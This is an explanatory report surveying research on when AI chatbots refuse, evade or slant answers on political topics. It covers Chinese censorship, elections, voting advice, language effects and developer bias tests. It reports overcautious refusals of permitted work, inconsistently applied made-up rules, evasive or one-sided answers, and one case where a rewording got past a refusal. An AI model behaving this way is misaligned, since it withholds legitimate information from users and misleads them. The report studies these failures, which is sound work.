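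According to the Board, eight of the ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, sometimes claimed to have a general rule against flyers about political leaders but broke it at other times, mostly for leaders of permissive jurisdictions.

Llama 4 Maverick gave a wider range of reasons, including sensitivity, possible harm and the law in "certain jurisdictions, including China". It refused to write any of the flyers about Xi Jinping or the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. But it wrote four of the five flyers about the Saudi crown prince and all five about Turkey's President Erdoğan, although Saudi Arabia and Turkey also punish critics. If it had applied a rule about local law consistently, it would have refused flyers about all five leaders.

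### Opinions from the models that answer

When the models gave an opinion, it often depended on whether the government was permissive or restrictive. They were more likely to say that users should support permissive governments, and more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive ones. The Board counted both answers as favourable to the government. It found no significant difference in the models' answers on whether a leader or government had done a good job.

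These results include only the questions that the models answered. Claude Opus 4.1 rarely gave an opinion, so it contributed little, whereas Grok 4 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and the two DeepSeek models almost always answered and dominate the totals. The Board's statistical analysis allows for some models being more favourable than others in general, but it can't fill in opinions that a model didn't give. The results are best read as describing the models that answered most often.

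Advice not to protest may not be "favourable" to a government either. Of 232 replies that advised against protesting in restrictive jurisdictions, 133 mentioned "risk" in the accompanying reasoning, compared with 18 of 145 in permissive ones. When Llama 4 Maverick answered whether to support a restrictive government, it never recommended doing so, but it often answered that there was no good reason to protest against one. Those answers may have been warnings about danger rather than approval of the government.

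A model can refuse few questions and still give one-sided answers. DeepSeek-V3 answered all 60 opinion questions about China, and the Board classed every answer as favourable. DeepSeek-R1 gave favourable answers to 84 percent of the questions it answered about China and 2 percent of those about Turkey. Counting only refusals on these questions would make both models look very open.

### Chinese politics

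Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026). The topics came from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. Pan and Xu generally asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

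The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it was under 100 characters and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This rule matched human and model judgments more than 90 percent of the time. It would miss a long, polite evasion, so the true refusal rates could be higher. The refusal rates for questions in Chinese were as follows.

| Model | Year | Origin | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
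| BaiChuan | 2023 | China | 60.23 percent |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | China | about 36 percent |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | China | 32 percent |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | China | 10 percent |
| Llama2-uncensored | 2023 | United States | 2.8 percent |
| Llama2 and GPT-4 | 2023 | United States | between 0 and 2.8 percent |
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | United States | 0 percent |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | United States | 0 percent |

Seven of the nine models date from 2023, so most of these figures are out of date. The two from 2025, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, still differ widely, but one model from each country is too few to show how Chinese and American models generally behaved that year.

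Even with refusals excluded, the Chinese models' replies were shorter on average. Pan and Xu also measured how many replies were "completely inaccurate", meaning that they failed to convey the key parts of the correct answer. The rate was about 22 percent for DeepSeek and 8.32 percent for BaiChuan and ChatGLM, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the models from outside China. This comparison leaves out Llama2 because it sometimes answered Chinese questions in English.

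BaiChuan's low figure of 8.32 percent is less reassuring because the model refuses three questions in five, which gives it fewer chances to be wrong. If that figure is a share of all its replies, including refusals, then about 21 percent of the answers it gave were completely inaccurate.

The label "completely inaccurate" also covers several kinds of failure, including omissions and false statements. One Chinese model disputed the premise of a question about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, on the grounds that no official information described him as one. Another described how the government manages the internet without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. A third described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

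#### Testing other explanations

Chinese models might refuse these questions for reasons other than complying with China's rules for generative AI. For example, their developers may have had less money or computing power, or built their products for customers with different interests. To test this, Pan and Xu separated out 30 less sensitive topics, such as regulations and historical events that people in China can discuss publicly. They chose these topics by judgment, then checked that the Chinese search engine Baidu returned information about them.

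The Chinese models refused the less sensitive questions much less often than the other questions, and the gap between the two groups of models shrank. This is good evidence against a general lack of ability or reluctance to answer, since either should have produced similar refusal rates on both sets of questions.

Gaps that appear only on sensitive subjects are weaker evidence against an explanation based on training data, because censorship removes those subjects from the Chinese internet and a model trained on what remains could have the same gaps. Pan and Xu addressed this by comparing languages. All the models they tested in both languages refused more often in Chinese than in English, which suggests that training data plays some part. But switching languages made much less difference than switching between Chinese and non-Chinese models. They conclude that training data can't account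 for the whole difference between the two groups of models.

The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before China's rules took effect in August 2023, and it refused far less than the Chinese models released later. This suggests that the rules increased refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its openness. Pan and Xu acknowledge that they cannot prove regulation caused the refusals, because they observed existing models at particular times.

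The refusals appear to depend on the content withheld. Answers to questions about dissidents and repression tend to embarrass the Chinese government, while answers on less sensitive topics are already available in China. A user who asked all 145 questions would probably come away with too favourable a picture of the government. The study doesn't show whether a model would also refuse a question about the same dissident or protest if the answer flattered the government, so the subject could be the trigger rather than the answer.

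An assistant may sometimes refuse a request because of its subject alone, even when the answer would embarrass no one. Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and it declined. They suspect the cause was a nearby rock inscription praising Mao Zedong. A tourist would have little reason to connect the refusal with politics.

### From blocked election questions to incomplete answers

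In 2024, Google's Gemini declined most questions about elections. Haman and Školník (2024), in *Who Would Chatbots Vote For?*, asked it every day for 24 days to rate the parties in each of the European Union's 27 member states. It answered 139 of 648 requests, or 21 percent, while ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, never refused. For most of the other requests, Gemini returned a canned message suggesting Google Search, which even the question "What are elections?" could trigger.

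Gemini replied 17 times out of 24 for Cyprus, 13 times for the Netherlands, once for Poland and never for seven other countries, including Spain. Haman and Školník used the same English wording throughout, so the prompts were closely matched. Gemini's refusal message also blocked a definition of elections, so it probably didn't depend on whether an answer would favour a particular party. The main harm was that users learned less about some countries' parties than about others'.

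At least some of the blocking that year happened outside the models. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, found signs in the web code of Microsoft's Copilot that a separate layer had been blocking election answers since May 2024. Companies can add or remove such filters without changing the model, so a refusal rate from one election may be a poor guide to the next.

Rewording a question could also get around a refusal. Fortune (2025) described an MIT study of the 2024 US election in which models would not directly predict the winner. The researchers could still infer predictions by asking about exit polls, including which candidate's voters were more representative of voters as a whole.

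*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models to predict exit-poll results on how favourably voters would view Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. Claude 3 Haiku answered for Trump but often refused for Harris, and one frequent reply was that it would not speculate about hypothetical exit polls. The researchers left out models that gave no usable prediction, so their results for the two candidates rest on slightly different sets of models. The direction of any resulting bias is unknown because nobody knows what Claude 3 Haiku would have predicted for Harris.

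By 2026, models rarely refused practical questions about voting. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models that June, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, about rules such as registration deadlines and voting by mail in ten US states. In English, 71 percent of replies were accurate and complete, 16 percent were incomplete or unclear, 6 percent were outdated and 6 percent were inaccurate. The researchers counted refusals separately, but these four categories cover about 99 percent of replies, so few if any were refusals.

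Omissions were a larger problem. Utah's mail ballots have a field for a four-digit identification number, but officials can still count a ballot without it by checking the voter's signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked directly about this rule, 10 of 12 replies mentioned the signature check, so the models could evidently supply the fact to voters who knew to ask for it. But of 36 replies to broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 mentioned the number, and only 4 of those explained the alternative. The other 5 might have led someone without the number to think their vote wouldn't count.

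The same researchers also asked leading questions that contained false or misleading claims about elections. In English, the models rejected the claim 91 percent of the time. Meta's Muse Spark gave an ambiguous reply to 22 percent of these questions and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18 percent, while no other model exceeded 4 percent. Such replies are evasions because they take no position on whether a factual claim is true. The models did better on well-known claims of past fraud than on broader worries such as the security of voting machines. De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that journalists have checked the fraud claims more thoroughly, so these evasions may reflect limited sources more than a decision to withhold an answer.

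The near absence of refusals may not carry over to consumer apps, since the researchers reached five of the six models through an API. They also asked each question only once. The products have also changed since. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), which the company updated on October 20, announced that ChatGPT now draws on US voting information from the organisation Democracy Works.

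### Advice on how to vote

Models still often decline to recommend a party, even to someone whose leaning is clear. *LLMs as voting advice machines*, from the AI Voting Advice Project, describes a test of 12 models with six invented American voters. Two called themselves liberal or conservative on both social and economic issues, two typically agreed with one party, and two agreed with a party on the issues but disliked its methods. The test dates from December 2025 or later, because it includes a version of GPT-5.2 from that month.

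The models refused 51.4 percent of the 1,440 requests. Rates ranged from 6.7 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 91.7 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.2 refused 66.7 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent for the older GPT-4o. When a model made a recommendation, it always chose the party that matched the voter's description, so the gaps were not due to an inability to match these voters to a party.

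The study's design partly explains the headline refusal rate. The system prompt allowed only three replies: "Democrat", "Republican" or "I cannot assist you." Listing a refusal as an option may encourage refusals, much as a "don't know" box does in a survey. The AI Voting Advice Project also expected a refusal for the two voters who disliked their party's methods. Without those two voters, the refusal rate falls to about 34 percent.

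How strongly the voters identified with a party mattered much more than which party it was.

| Voter's description | Refusals, Democratic-leaning voter | Refusals, Republican-leaning voter |
|---|---|---|
| Socially and economically liberal or conservative | 5.8 percent | 11.2 percent |
| Typically agrees with the party | 56.2 percent | 63.7 percent |
| Agrees on the issues but dislikes the methods | 87.5 percent | 83.8 percent |

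Across the 12 models, the party a model would have named seems to have had at most a small effect on whether it declined to recommend one. Gemini 3 Flash may be an exception, since it made only ten recommendations, all for the Democrats. The project used just six voter descriptions, so this is a reason to test the model further rather than proof of a general preference.

The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) found a starker difference when it tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini in March 2026, shortly before Hungary's parliamentary election. For *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), Liberties researchers wrote lists of political views that exactly matched a party's positions. They then asked the chatbots which party to vote for, repeating each request ten times.

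Gemini explicitly recommended a party only when the views matched those of Fidesz, the governing party. It identified Fidesz correctly every time, but when given the positions of Tisza, the main opposition party, it named Tisza as the best match in only 10 percent of cases. ChatGPT mentioned Tisza in only 20 percent of its replies to those positions. When the researchers asked for percentage matches instead, ChatGPT declined in 10 percent of cases and in the rest scored many parties, including some that weren't running, but never Tisza.

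Here the gaps clearly varied with the party that the correct answer would have named, but that doesn't show that either system favoured Fidesz. Tisza had only recently become a major party, and both systems kept mentioning parties that were not standing, so they may have been relying on old information. Liberties describes its results as preliminary, and ten repetitions are too few to give precise rates. The answers would still have steered a Tisza sympathiser who trusted them towards another party.

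Simon's *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?* summarises the full study, which covered five parties. The systems often said they could not tell people how to vote, then ranked the parties anyway. An auditor who labelled those replies by their first sentence would count them as refusals and miss the advice that followed.

Some critics complained in 2026 that election chatbots refused too little. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026) summarises a study by the campaign group Ekō, which found that Meta AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok recommended candidates before Brazil's elections, in violation of electoral law. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported similar concerns in the United States. Refusing to recommend anyone may be the better policy for such requests,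 but it has to apply to every party.

### Interviews about gun violence

Uneven refusals can also distort research unrelated to governments. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) used language models to code interviews with 21 Black men who had survived firearm violence in the Washington, DC, area. Coding here means labelling passages with themes such as masculinity or retaliation. Human coders had already labelled the interviews, so the researchers could compare the results.

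Zhu and colleagues used two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, on university servers to keep the interviews private. In most of their 118 experiments, they split the transcripts into short passages and asked the models for the themes in each one. The models refused 44 percent of requests on average, but the rate varied greatly between setups, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The researchers did not test larger or newer models, which might behave differently.

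The refusals most often cited graphic descriptions of violence. Some cited a ban on content that "promotes or glorifies violence", although the researchers had told the models that they were analysing survivors' experiences. Passages about sex or race also often led to refusals, even though these were central subjects of the original interviews. A racial slur almost guaranteed a refusal, even when the speaker was not using it as an insult. The models ignored up to 65 percent of what some of the men had described.

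This is the clearest case of refusals that depend on the content withheld, because the models had been given the passages. In Zhu and colleagues' best experiments, both models' first lists of themes still covered all 11 of the human coders' main themes. They also found almost no correlation between the share of requests refused and the share of human themes captured. The interviews averaged about 11,500 words, so a model could refuse many requests and still capture a theme that came up repeatedly.

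But an analysis can find a theme and still misjudge how common it is. Suppose 40 of 100 passages describe violence, and a model refuses to process 30 of those and 10 of the other 60. Violence will still be on the list of themes, but it will appear in only 10 of the 60 remaining passages, or 17 percent instead of 40. Someone who reads only the finished analysis may conclude that violence played a much smaller part in these men's lives than they said.

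## Does the language of a question change whether it is answered?

The language of a question often changes whether an assistant answers it, but which languages get more refusals depends on the model. Some models refuse more often in languages with little text online, others in German or French. The best-known case involves questions about the President of Russia put to Bard, Google's earlier chatbot.

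### Questions about Vladimir Putin

In *The silence of the LLMs*, Urman and Makhortykh (2025) asked Bard, Microsoft's Bing Chat and three versions of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) political questions in Russian, Ukrainian and English. Bard consistently refused to answer questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gives the refusal rates as 90 percent in Russian and 19 percent in English.

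The researchers also asked about Russian opposition figures and about American and Ukrainian politicians. A chatbot that was simply bad at Russian should have had trouble with questions about all of them. Bard evidently did answer questions about Putin's opponents, since it was more likely than the other chatbots to make false claims about people such as Alexei Navalny and Volodymyr Zelenskyy. A Russian speaker using Bard could therefore learn little about Putin but pick up false claims about his opponents.

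Bard refused even when Google Search offered the relevant information, so a lack of sources is an unlikely cause. According to leaks from the Russian technology company Yandex, the Russian authorities had issued censorship guidelines. Bard's refusals generally matched these guidelines, but that doesn't show that Google was following them, because a cautious filter on Russian political topics could produce much the same pattern.

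Google renamed Bard as Gemini in February 2024 and has replaced the underlying models several times, so the figures of 90 and 19 percent are for a version that is no longer available. When Urman and Makhortykh later checked Gemini, they found that it restricted more political information than Google had officially confirmed.

A newer Google model still refuses unevenly across languages, but in a different way. Barmettler gave nine models the official information on 48 Swiss referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026 and told them to vote yes or no. When Gemini 3.1 Pro saw only a short summary, it refused 98 percent of the time in German but 54 percent in Romansh, a Swiss language with about 60,000 regular speakers. With the full text, including the arguments for and against, its refusal rate fell to 13 percent. In French, Grok 4.20 instead refused more often with the longer texts,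 50 to 73 percent of the time compared with less than 9 percent with the summary alone. GPT-5.4 gave the same vote in all four national languages on 97.9 percent of the referendums.

The models withheld votes rather than facts, so these refusals are weaker evidence about what users learn than the responses to the Putin questions. Barmettler also counted ambiguous and multi-paragraph replies as refusals, so a model that explained its vote at length or garbled the Romansh word for "yes" could have added to the total. Repeating the Putin questions on a current version of Gemini would better test what has changed.

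### Refusals and omissions in six languages

Noels and colleagues asked 14 models from 2024 to describe political figures and found no single language in which models refused most. Only the two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, clearly refused most in their home language. Their refusal rates in Russian were very high, and YandexGPT also refused often in Spanish. DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral refused most in Arabic, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o refused more often in Chinese.

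Refusals also depended on whom the question was about. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about people born in China than about anyone else, and the Russian models did the same for people born in Russia. Some refusals may be honest, because the judge also counted replies in which a model said it didn't know the person. YandexGPT's reply to a question in Russian about Hunter Biden is harder to excuse, because the model stated that many websites had information on the topic and linked to a search engine.

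The researchers measured omissions separately, using only the descriptions that models provided. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared each description with three lists: the United Nations' development goals, the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and international crimes such as genocide. For each item, it recorded whether the description credited the person with advancing the cause, accused them of harming it, did both, or did neither. A missing accusation or credit counted as an omission if at least 80 percent of the models had included it.

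For example, this method found 310 people from one group of developed countries whom at least 80 percent of the models accused of the same crime. GPT-4o left out such an accusation for 9 percent of them.

Models that refused often were rarely the ones that omitted the most information. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused questions about Chinese figures, but it often omitted information about them. YandexGPT was an exception because it did both often, although a model can't omit anything about a person it refuses to discuss.

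The omission results are less certain than the refusal results. For people born in China, the models agreed on a crime-related accusation or credit in only 9 of 57 cases, so a single omission changes a model's rate by 11 percentage points. Most of the models were Western, so under the 80 percent rule a Western consensus may count as the complete account. Wenxiaoyan, YandexGPT and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had high omission rates, but they also wrote shorter answers, which leave less room for detail. The main comparison was in English, the only language all 14 models supported, so it shows more about differences between models than between languages.

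### One language in two scripts

Comparing a question in Russian and English introduces differences in grammar, translation and available sources. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, avoided most of these differences by comparing Simplified Chinese characters, used mainly in mainland China, with Traditional ones, used mainly in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The same sentence can be written in either script, but computers encode many of the characters differently, so a model can treat the two versions differently.

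Between November 2024 and January 2025, the researchers asked seven Western models to "tell me about" 1,147 subjects that are sensitive in China. These were 582 terms from Chinese censors' blocklists, 500 political prisoners, and 65 political, religious and American subjects. As a control, they asked about 491 ordinary nouns. They sent every prompt ten times in each script.

Overall, the models refused more often in Traditional Chinese than in Simplified Chinese. The opposite should have happened if censored text from mainland China made them reluctant to answer.

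| Model | Refusals, Traditional | Refusals, Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4,392 | 2,665 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2,182 | 2,019 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1,511 | 1,078 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 677 | 905 |
| GPT-4o | 524 | 726 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 282 | 220 |
| Llama 3.2 | 267 | 237 |
| Total | 9,835 | 7,850 |

Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for 87 percent of the difference in total refusals between the two scripts, and two models refused more in Simplified Chinese. Sexual terms drew more refusals than any other category, so the totals are a poor measure of refusals on political topics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose refusals of the control nouns differed significantly between the scripts, which suggests that the script mostly affects refusals on sensitive subjects.

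The content of the answers followed a different pattern. When asked about the Uyghurs in Traditional characters, ChatGPT described surveillance, camps and international condemnation. In Simplified characters, it described festivals, dance and handicrafts, then mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority. The researchers also trained a classifier to distinguish articles in Baidu's censored encyclopedia from those in Chinese Wikipedia. By this measure, answers from GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and both Gemini models resembled the censored source more in Simplified Chinese than in Traditional, although the two Claude models showed the opposite pattern. A person writing to Gemini 1.5 Flash in Simplified characters would have received more answers, but more of them would have resembled censored text.

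In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) also found that language can change the slant of answers much more than it changes the refusal rate. They asked four models to write letters, reports and other texts about 30 issues concerning China, first in English and then in Chinese. A judge scored each text on a scale from wholly favourable to wholly critical.

| Model | Refusals, English to Chinese | Wholly favourable texts, English to Chinese |
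|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5 to 3.7 percent | 10.9 to 30.2 percent |
| Qwen-3 | 1.7 to 5.3 percent | 6.3 to 29.5 percent |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4 to 0.9 percent | 6.0 to 22.1 percent |
| Llama-3.3 | 1.5 to 1.6 percent | 7.0 to 16.7 percent |

The two Chinese models refused more often in Chinese, as Pan and Xu found with factual questions. But refusals remained rare, and counting only refusals would have missed most of the change between languages.

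### Languages with little training text

Speakers of smaller languages may get fewer direct answers on sensitive subjects. *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, on 1,118 sensitive questions and statements in 13 languages, and collected more than 700,000 replies. It counts complete refusals separately from "soft moderation", which includes evasions, heavy disclaimers, partial answers and falsehoods.

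Zulu had the highest combined rate of complete refusals and soft moderation, at 33.8 percent, compared with 27.6 percent for German and 22.4 percent for Portuguese, the lowest. German had the most complete refusals, at 13.3 percent. About 9 percent of Zulu replies were complete refusals and 24.9 percent were soft moderation, so Zulu speakers were more likely to get replies that are harder to recognise as gaps.

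However, soft moderation is broader than abstention. Many of the prompts were hateful statements rather than questions, and the researchers counted a reply that politely disagreed with one as soft moderation. Their three judges also gave very different results. A classifier they had trained flagged 53.9 percent of replies, while Gemini and ChatGPT each flagged about 16 percent. The ranking of languages might change with a different judge.

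The same researchers tested whether the user's location matters by sending prompts through servers in 12 countries. Russia had the highest rate of moderated replies, at 33.0 percent against an average of 29.8 percent. This may be because the Russian average covers a different set of models. OpenAI and Google did not offer their models in Russia, but Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the highest rate of any model, was available there.

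Comparisons within one model avoid this problem. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated over half of its replies to political statements about Germany for prompts sent from India, about 35 percent for those from Germany, and about 29 percent for those from Brazil. The researchers chose some of the statements at random and did not repeat prompts to account for chance variation, so the true effect of location could be smaller.

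Some models refuse harmless requests much more often in smaller languages. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of South Asian languages, an early version of Mistral 7B refused 61.6 percent of harmless prompts in Punjabi. Qwen and Llama models refused around 22 to 33 percent in most of the languages. Grok 3 and GPT-4o refused least, so high refusal rates in these languages are avoidable.

### Weighing the explanations

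When a model understands a language less well, it seems more likely to answer ordinary medical questions badly than to refuse them. *HealMed* (2026), a medical test in nine languages, found that 14 models were on average 15.4 percentage points less accurate in Swahili than in English, and 28.9 points less accurate in Zulu. But in a separate count of refusals by four OpenAI and Google models, GPT-4o refused none of 400 open-ended questions in English, six in Swahili and eight in Zulu, and the newer GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash refused none in either African language. The count did not include the weakest models, so this pattern may not hold for them.

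An auditor who relies on machine translation could also mistake a badly worded question for a weakness in the model. When medical experts corrected the machine-translated questions in *HealMed*, the models' measured accuracy in Zulu changed by an average of 5.8 points, rising in some cases and falling in others.

A second explanation is that developers do most of their safety training in English. Models might then fail to recognise harmful requests in other languages, or apply what they learned too broadly. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) contains evidence of both. With prompts that suggested ordinary use, Qwen3 32B refused 80.9 percent of harmful requests in English but only 63.8 percent in Kannada, a language of southern India. Gemma 3 27B refused 71.9 percent in English and 93.0 percent in Kannada. Because this explanation can account for both results, it is hard to disprove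 unless researchers know how each developer trained its model.

The amount of text available in a language doesn't fully explain how often models refuse either. Yu, Choi and Kim (2025), in *Delving into Multilingual Ethical Bias*, asked models for deliberately unacceptable answers to questions about human rights. Refusals were most common in Hindi, Chinese and Korean and least common in German, whereas Lipphardt and colleagues found the most complete refusals in German. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that mentioning a supreme court in harmless prompts made the Swiss model Apertus refuse far more in French but had a much weaker effect in German, although both languages have plenty of text.

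Differences in source texts explain what models write better than they explain whether models answer. A model trained on censored Simplified Chinese text, including state media, may repeat its emphasis. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove this because the companies don't disclose their training data. When they wrote the questions in English but asked for answers in Chinese, refusals across the two scripts fell by about half, from 17,685 to 8,741. The models wrote about more of the same subjects in Chinese when the question was in English, so the wording of the question seems to have triggered many of the refusals.

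The fourth explanation is a deliberate filter, and the clearest evidence comes from Yandex's assistant, Alice. In a January 2026 study reported by Euronews (2026), the research group Policy Genome asked six chatbots about seven subjects of Russian disinformation. Each question was asked in English, Ukrainian and Russian, according to the researcher's account in the Kyiv Independent. Alice refused six of the seven questions in English (86 percent). In Russian it refused none, but endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86 percent of its replies.

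According to the European Leadership Network's *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, Alice also generated a truthful answer about the Bucha massacre, then replaced it with a refusal before the user could see it. This single case shows that a filter exists, because a model that lacked the facts could not have written the answer. However, seven questions are too few to estimate rates precisely.

Most filters leave less obvious traces. In the test by Noels and colleagues, GigaChat and YandexGPT often returned canned messages, which also point to a filter. Lipphardt and colleagues compared DeepSeek V3 on the company's own service with a copy on the researchers' servers. The service moderated 41.4 percent of replies to statements about religion in China, compared with about 24 percent for the copy. The paper's detailed results show more soft moderation on the company's service and little difference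 in complete refusals, although its abstract reverses DeepSeek's overall gap.

To tell these explanations apart, an auditor would need to change one thing at a time. Asking about both sensitive and routine subjects, as Pan and Xu did, would help rule out weak ability, provided the prompts were matched and native speakers had checked the translations. Changing the language of the question and of the answer independently would show which one triggers a refusal, and running the same model with and without the company's service would isolate the effect of any filter in that service. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) took a similar approach to translation. It varied the language of the original text, the translation and the instruction separately, then held the content fixed to isolate the effect of the instruction.

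The effects of safety training and source texts are the hardest for outsiders to tell apart, because both shape the model itself. A developer could test the model before and after safety training. If the language gap appeared only afterward, the source texts alone could not explain it.

### What a bilingual auditor can see

Suppose there are 20 documented facts about a governor, 8 of them unfavourable. When asked about them in Russian, an assistant declines questions about four of the unfavourable facts. When asked in English, it answers those four questions but declines questions about four favourable facts, perhaps because a filter misclassifies praise as propaganda.

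| | Answers received | Unfavourable answers | Unfavourable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian speaker | 16 | 4 | 25 percent |
| English speaker | 16 | 8 | 50 percent |
| Auditor who combines both | 20 | 8 | 40 percent |

Each user sees four refusals and 16 true answers. Neither knows that the assistant answers those four questions in the other language, so neither can tell which way their view is biased. The Russian speaker thinks too well of the governor and the English speaker too badly. If they compared answers through an interpreter, each might suspect the other of repeating propaganda.

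A bilingual auditor can find the problem only by matching the questions and checking which ones went unanswered in each language, because the refusal rate is 20 percent in both. Yu and colleagues compared languages with McNemar's test, which uses the questions refused in one language but not the other. If *b* is the number refused only in Russian and *c* the number refused only in English, the statistic is (*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*). Here both numbers are four, so the statistic is zero and the test finds no difference between the languages, even though eight questions were answered in only one of them.

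The auditor can fill the Russian gaps with the English answers because the example concerns documented facts. That would be riskier with summaries or assessments because, as Lim and Röttger's results show, a model may write something much more favourable in one language than in another. Its English answer may therefore differ from the one it would have given in Russian.

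## Do refusals depend on party or on who is asking?

An AI assistant might decline more questions about one party than about another, or more questions from some users than from others. Tests that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2025 found few refusals on American political topics. There is stronger evidence that some assistants respond differently depending on a user's politics or education, but the direction of the difference varies between models, and much of this evidence concerns opinions rather than facts.

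### Poems about Trump and Biden

A tweet in early 2023 showed that ChatGPT refused to write a poem about the positive attributes of Donald Trump, then a former president, but wrote one about Joe Biden, who was in office. *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (Guynn, 2023) reports ChatGPT's explanation that its programming ruled out content that is "partisan, biased or political in nature". The Biden poem, which called him "a leader with a heart so true", broke that rule.

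According to Semafor's *ChatGPT's creators can't figure out why it won't talk about Trump*, the tweet had 29 million views, and people who worked at OpenAI could not explain the refusal. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the company's researchers had noticed it refusing a class of requests that it should have answered. The refusal may therefore have been an accident of training rather than a decision to favour Biden. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, got the same result in mid-April with a shorter prompt that asked only for a poem about a named president. When Brookings tried again in early May, ChatGPT wrote the Trump poem too.

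The two requests were identical except for the name, but party was not the only difference between the two men. One was in office and the other was not, and people had written very different things about them. To show that party made the difference, an auditor would need to compare many politicians from each party and repeat each request.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics. The versions range from liberal and emotionally charged, through neutral, to conservative and emotionally charged. An LLM judge, GPT-5 thinking, scored each reply from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a valid reason.

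A reason is valid if OpenAI's published rules for its models allow it. The test can therefore catch refusals that break the rules, but it can't show whether the rules themselves lead to more refusals for one side.

OpenAI found that unjustified refusals were rare in all four models it tested: GPT-4o, o3 and two versions of GPT-5. The worst-case bias scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, and the GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30 percent lower than earlier models. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's replies to real users showed any sign of political bias. That figure is low partly because most conversations aren't about politics, so it is weak evidence of how often bias appears in political conversations.

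The five versions of a question differ in more than political slant. On immigration, the mildly liberal version asks why conservatives oppose immigrants coming across the southern border, while the mildly conservative one asks about the biggest costs of an open border. If a model refused only one of these, it could be because one asks about people's motives and the other about costs.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses more closely matched requests. Its test has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposing political perspectives, such as Democratic and Republican views on healthcare. The tasks include essays, stories, jokes and analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the LLM judge, recorded a refusal whenever a model declined to help or answer, even when a company's rules allowed it to decline. It also scored even-handedness,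 meaning whether both sides got similarly detailed and helpful replies.

| Model | Refusals | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | near 0 percent | 96 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 percent | 94 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 percent | 95 percent |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9 percent | 66 percent |

The refusal rates combine both sides, so you can't tell from them which side a model refused more often. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5 percent of 2,700 prompts, or about 135. It could have refused 5 percent of the prompts from each side, or 10 percent from one side and none from the other.

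The even-handedness score should fall when a model refuses only one prompt in a pair, but it also falls when the model answers both and gives one side a weaker reply. With a 9 percent refusal rate, Llama 4 Maverick could have refused a prompt in at most 18 percent of the pairs, yet its score was 34 points short of perfect. If the score is roughly the share of even-handed pairs, at least about half of the shortfall came from unequal answers.

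How the judge scores evasive replies also affects the results. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 judged 250 of the prompts. GPT-5 and the original judge disagreed most about Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a reply that sounded helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request. Across models, their refusal scores had a correlation of 0.82, so they broadly agreed on which models refused most.

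Anthropic tested mostly US politics and sent only one prompt per conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3 percent of these prompts, but in the Oversight Board's test it refused 59 percent of requests to criticise restrictive governments. The prompts and settings differed, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but a low refusal rate on American politics doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere.

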